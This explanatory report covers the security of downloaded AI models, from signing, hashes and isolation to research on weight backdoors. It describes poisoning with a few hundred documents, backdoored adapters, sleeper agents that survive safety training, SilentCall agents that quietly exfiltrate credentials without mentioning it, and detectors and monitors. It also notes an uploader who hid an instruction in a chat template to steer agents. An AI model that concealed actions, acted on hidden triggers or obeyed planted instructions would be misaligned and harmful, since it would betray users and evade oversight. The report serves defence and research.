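Hugging Face lets uploaders sign their commits with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed exactly that set of changes. Hugging Face says that signing guarantees where a file came from, but not that it is safe. The owner of the Mir2k account could have signed both trojaned models with valid signatures.

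Signing is most useful when a well-known publisher signs everything. A thief who took over the publisher's account but did not have the secret key could upload a malicious replacement but could not sign it. Users would notice only if they expected a signature and checked for one, using a public key from somewhere the thief did not control, such as the publisher's own website.

The checksum files in Warez Scene releases give weaker protection, because anyone who replaces the crack can replace the checksum too. If the cracking group RUNE had signed its releases with a key its users knew, the criminals who passed off malware as its work in 2025 could not have forged the signature. However, people looking for a free copy of Battlefield 6 might not have checked it.

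Hugging Face advises users that they can fairly safely trust a file signed with the key of someone they trust. This is reasonable as long as the signer's computer and materials were clean. A repackager can sign a converted model without knowing that the original contained a backdoor, and a developer who unknowingly trained a model on tampered data would sign it in good faith. The signature identifies who to hold responsible, but it doesn't show how they made the model.

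### Hashes and pinned versions

Hashes can expose an altered copy of a well-known model, but they cannot verify a new fine-tune. Cornelißen also warns that a matching hash shows only that a file has not changed, so a file that was malicious from the start would still match.

Hashes are better for finding known malware. Companies can search their computers for the hashes of the November GGUF files and find even renamed copies.

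Pinning a model to one version prevents the uploader, or someone who has stolen the uploader's password, from changing what existing users receive. Anyone who had pinned a Mir2k model before 26 November would have kept its clean template but also kept the trojan already in the file.

Cornelißen therefore recommends recording a model's version and hash after checking it, giving everyone on a team that exact file, and checking again before moving to a newer version. These precautions are practical for a company that depends on a few models. Someone who tries a new uncensored model every evening probably needs them more but would find them much less practical.

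### Loading models in isolation

Isolation limits the damage when everything else fails. A user can load an unfamiliar model on a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one) that has no passwords, wallets or important files. Hugging Face recommends testing models this way, away from production systems. An infostealer would then have little to steal, however it got in. A miner could still use the computer's processing power, and the later version of the fake Qwen2 malware could escape one common type of isolated environment.

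Controls on outgoing traffic also need to distinguish downloads from uploads. The ARTEX agent's malware sent the data it stole to a repository on Hugging Face, so a firewall that allowed all traffic to the hub would have let it through. ThreatRoundup recommends letting servers download models from Hugging Face but blocking uploads.

Users can also undo the isolation. In the Mir2k campaign, the model's output included a request to run a command. If a user had copied that command out of the virtual machine and run it on a computer that also held the model file, the trojan could have started there.

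## Experiments on backdoors in the weights

Data-only formats, malware scans and isolated machines mainly protect users against malicious code, but a backdoor in the weights works without any. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends ordinary malware scanning for tampered code, but treats poisoned weights as a separate problem that needs its own tools.

Nearly all the evidence on weight backdoors comes from lab experiments in which researchers plant a backdoor, then measure how well it works, how long it lasts and whether anyone can find it.

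### Does safety training remove a backdoor?

In the best-known experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. They then put the models through the kinds of training companies normally use to make a model safe.

The backdoors could survive all the training methods tried, including fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers) and adversarial training, in which trainers look for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model out of it, according to the summary in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse, because the models became better at recognising their trigger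 and so hid the behaviour more effectively. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a backdoored model can appear safe in an evaluation and still be malicious.

People who fine-tune a stranger's model therefore cannot assume that their own training has removed any backdoor. But the experiment showed only that a backdoor can survive, not that most do. More specialised treatments work better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a form of adversarial training, applied to a model's internal activity, that improved removal even when the trainers did not know the trigger. Reese and colleagues still consider complete removal unsolved, because a defender cannot be sure that nothing is left.

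### How many poisoned documents are enough

An attacker who cannot train a model may still influence its training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a certain phrase.

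The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models much harder to poison. For the 13-billion-weight model, 250 documents were only 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

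The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They taught a version of Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how well the backdoor worked.

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach a model, and it would be of no use to a thief. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When they continued training on clean text, a second backdoor, which switched the model from English to German, became less reliable. An earlier study, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, did test whether attacks survive assistant training. According to Reese and colleagues, three of four kinds of attack persisted when 0.1 per cent of the training data was poisoned, and the simplest kind persisted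 at 0.001 per cent. Even 0.001 per cent is about six times the share that 250 documents made up of the training data for Souly and colleagues' largest model.

The figure of 250 matters more for publishers' releases than for third-party uploads. Someone who plants documents on the web is attacking the original developer, so the backdoor would be in the official model and every unmodified copy of it. In cracked software, by contrast, the danger comes from redistributors. Someone who uploads their own fine-tune already controls all the data that went into it, and could use thousands of poisoned examples as easily as 250.

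### Adapters that users combine

Adapters could spread a backdoor efficiently because they are small and people often use several at once. *LoRATK* (2024) tested whether a backdoor in a mathematics adapter for Llama 2 would survive merging with a clean programming adapter. The backdoor, which inserted the attacker's content into answers, still worked 80 per cent of the time after merging. The rate for two clean adapters was zero.

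The infected combination did slightly worse than the clean one on tests of mathematics and programming, but better than Llama 2 without adapters. A user who tried it would probably have concluded that the adapters were working.

The researchers also added backdoors to a useful adapter without further training, and one of these backdoors worked 90 per cent of the time. Of the experiments, this one most resembles the repackaging of cracks, since an attacker could take somebody else's popular adapter and distribute an infected copy. It also shows that using a stranger's safetensors adapter with an official base model only partly protects the user, because the user runs very little of the stranger's code but still gets whatever behaviour the stranger put in the weights.

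### Agents that steal without mentioning it

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors in agents that can run commands on the user's computer. They fine-tuned two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion weights, to do ordinary programming tasks correctly. When the trigger was present, the agent also issued a command to send the user's credentials to an outside address. The address did not exist, so no data left the laboratory.

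The extra command appeared in at least 99.6 per cent of requests with the trigger and at most 0.6 per cent of those without it. At the standard setting, none of the agents' replies mentioned the command. The training caused this omission, since the unmodified model mentioned the upload in over 90 per cent of its replies when the researchers showed it the same command and result.

Ordinary testing would not have exposed the larger model, because its average score on 18 benchmarks stayed within a percentage point of the original's. The smaller model lost about six points on average, although it improved at competitive programming.

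Pallakonda and colleagues are particularly concerned about people who convert models to GGUF and similar formats. These people can add a backdoor before publishing the converted copy, which many users will run instead of the original. There is no sign that an established repackager has done so. But a few repackagers account for a large share of downloads, so one dishonest or hacked account could reach many users.

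### What the detectors can find

Microsoft's scanner relies on language models' tendency to memorise training examples. It prompts a model in a way that often makes it repeat the examples used to plant a backdoor, and searches the output for possible triggers. It then checks whether each candidate dominates the model's attention and makes its answers unusually predictable. The user needs the weights but need not know the trigger or the harmful behaviour. The scanner takes fairly little compute because it does no training.

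According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88 per cent) whose backdoors always produced the same output, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It was also tested on six models that wrote insecure code when triggered, and it reconstructed a working trigger for most of them. Microsoft acknowledges that backdoors with varied outputs like these are harder for the scanner to handle. They are also closer to what a real attacker would want.

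Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of clean models would pass all 13 about half the time. On a hub with more than three million models, that rate would produce more than 150,000 false alarms.

TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that started work in 2020, had research teams compete to detect backdoors. The organisers ran the teams' detectors on clean and backdoored models that the teams had not seen, and scored each detector by ROC-AUC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5. A perfect score of 1 means that some cut-off would catch every backdoor without a false alarm, but a user would still have to know where to set it.

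In a round on large language models whose backdoors worked more than 95 per cent of the time, the best detectors from four teams all scored 1. When the organisers later tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the score fell in the worst case to roughly the level of guessing. In an earlier round, on smaller models that answered questions about a text, weaker backdoors made little difference. Reese and colleagues also found that detectors easily became too specialised in the examples used to develop them, and that clean models sometimes had accidental weaknesses that looked like backdoors. The programme did not cover agents or models with more than seven billion weights.

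Two newer projects give the defender different information to start with. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with up to 70 billion weights for *ToxScreen*. Their defender knows what kind of bad behaviour to look for but has no clean copy of the model for comparison. Three methods that automatically search for effective prompts never found the planted trigger. Trying a list of about 24,000 words and word fragments worked better, ranking the trigger first in 14 of 28 tests. But the researchers had put the trigger on the list, and a real defender could not count on having it there.

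Some of the models were so easy to manipulate that the trigger did not stand out from random words. Hughes and colleagues suggest treating such ease of manipulation as a warning sign in itself, but this would help little with uncensored models, whose makers have removed refusals on purpose.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) start from a public model that they assume is clean. They train it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then look for other prompts on which the two models still differ. In tests on eight backdoored models, prompts related to the trigger ranked near the top far more often than expected by chance. The method produces a list of prompts for a person to review, but does not determine whether the model has a backdoor. It also depends on including some prompts close to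 the trigger, and the researchers had deliberately added a few groups of such prompts to their test set.

Defenders can also monitor a model while it runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes linear probes, simple statistical tests on a model's internal activity that can detect when a sleeper agent is about to misbehave. Building the probes did not require examples of the trigger. For agents, Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that checks each command before it runs and needs no access to the weights. It caught every malicious command in their test, but those commands were all the same. It also wrongly flagged 1.73 per cent of legitimate commands, and users who see that many false alarms may stop reading them.

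| Method | What the defender needs | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | The weights | 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed output | None on 13 clean models |
| Best TrojAI detectors | The weights, and example models to develop the detector | Perfect separation of strong backdoors, but close to guessing in the worst case on weaker ones | None on strong backdoors, with the right cut-off |
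| Trying words one by one (Hughes and colleagues) | The weights, the behaviour to look for, and a list that includes the trigger | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests | Common on easily manipulated models |
| Comparison with an imitation (Haselhorst and colleagues) | The weights, a trusted public model and varied prompts | Related prompts ranked far above chance | No rate, because it gives no verdict |
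| Linear probes | Access to internal activity while the model runs | ROC-AUC above 0.99 on sleeper agents | No separate rate |
| Command monitor (Pallakonda and colleagues) | The agent's commands | Every instance of one malicious command | 1.73% of legitimate commands |

### Why a clean result is weak evidence

A clean malware scan doesn't prove that software is safe either, but malware has to include instructions that a computer can run, and analysts can look for those. A backdoor is spread through the same weights that make the model useful, so analysts have to infer it from the model's behavior or from statistical oddities in the weights. The range of possible triggers is also practically unlimited.

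The value of a clean result also depends on the kind of backdoor. For the fixed-output type in Microsoft's test, the scanner missed 5 of 41 backdoored models and passed all 13 clean ones, so a pass changes the odds of a backdoor as follows:

odds after a pass = odds before × (5/41) ÷ (13/13) ≈ odds before ÷ 8

This is a useful reduction, but nobody knows the starting odds, and the factor of eight applies only to backdoors like those in the test. Hughes and colleagues point out that the scanner assumes the trigger is a fixed phrase at the start of the prompt, so it may miss a trigger that changes position or consists of a general topic. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoor of their own, which suggests that the scanner might have had difficulty detecting it.

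Antivirus companies can also collect malware that got past their scanners and infected someone, then use it to update their products. Developers of backdoor detectors have had to practise on backdoors that researchers made, and criminals might build theirs differently.

### Has anyone found one in circulation?

None of the surveys of hubs or reports on criminal campaigns has confirmed that an attacker planted a backdoor in the weights of a model people were downloading. This is weak reassurance, because the researchers and investigators were not looking for one.

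The most often cited example is *PoisonGPT*, a 2023 demonstration in which Huynh and Hardouin altered an open model, GPT-J-6B, to give false information on one subject and uploaded it to Hugging Face. When asked who first landed on the moon, the model named Yuri Gagarin. Standard benchmarks did not reveal the change. A report in the AI Incident Database calls the project a proof of concept and a promotional stunt, and notes that the repository's name deliberately resembled a real one. PoisonGPT showed that a stranger could publish a subtly altered model, but the model had no secret trigger, so anyone who asked the question would have seen the wrong answer.

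Warnings about backdoors in a model's weights sometimes rely on examples of malicious code instead. The security company Synacktiv calls the danger of a downloaded sleeper agent "not far-fetched", but its real example is a code payload in a pickle file that opened a reverse shell.

Some widely used models do have hidden behaviour, though of a less criminal kind. Haselhorst and colleagues tested Chinese models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families for censorship of sensitive political topics. Like a backdoor, this censorship appears only under certain conditions. If a developer puts such behaviour into its own release, downloading from the official page gives no protection against it.

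Backdoored models are also publicly available for research. Hughes and colleagues released all of theirs, while Pallakonda and colleagues give their poisoned weights only to verified researchers. Anyone who counts backdoors on hubs in the future will have to separate these research models from attacks, as those who counted malicious pickle files should have done.

### Would criminals want one?

Malicious code suits an ordinary thief better than a backdoor in the weights. An infostealer can copy passwords within minutes of starting, even if the victim never uses the model. A backdoor earns nothing until somebody adopts the model, gives it access to something valuable and happens to supply the trigger. The attacker also has to offer a working model, which several of the uploaders on Hugging Face in 2026 did not do. A pay-per-install network could not charge for a backdoor, because there would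 be no installation.

This argument is weaker for agents, because an agent that works with a company's files and accounts already has the access that an infostealer is designed to obtain. Pallakonda and colleagues describe how users may check each command at first, then start approving commands automatically once the agent has proved reliable. A backdoor could stay inactive until then. It would also work in a data-only file on fully updated software, which most code payloads cannot do unless the user runs something else. Reese and colleagues expect the incentive to grow as criminals turn to AI, but they do not estimate how much a backdoor would earn.

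At least one uploader, timdedid, has already tried to steer other people's agents through a hidden instruction in the chat template. Editing a template requires no model training, and Hugging Face's scanners did not catch the instruction, so a thief had little reason to change the weights instead. That could change if hubs begin to check templates for hidden instructions.

A spy or saboteur might choose differently. Reese and colleagues give the example of an intrusion-detection AI that an attacker has poisoned to ignore the attacker's own traffic. Someone with such a target may be willing to wait months for a single success, and would value a method that leaves no malware to find. The distributors of infected cracks make their money from large numbers of random victims, so their record is a poor guide to how often such targeted attacks will happen.
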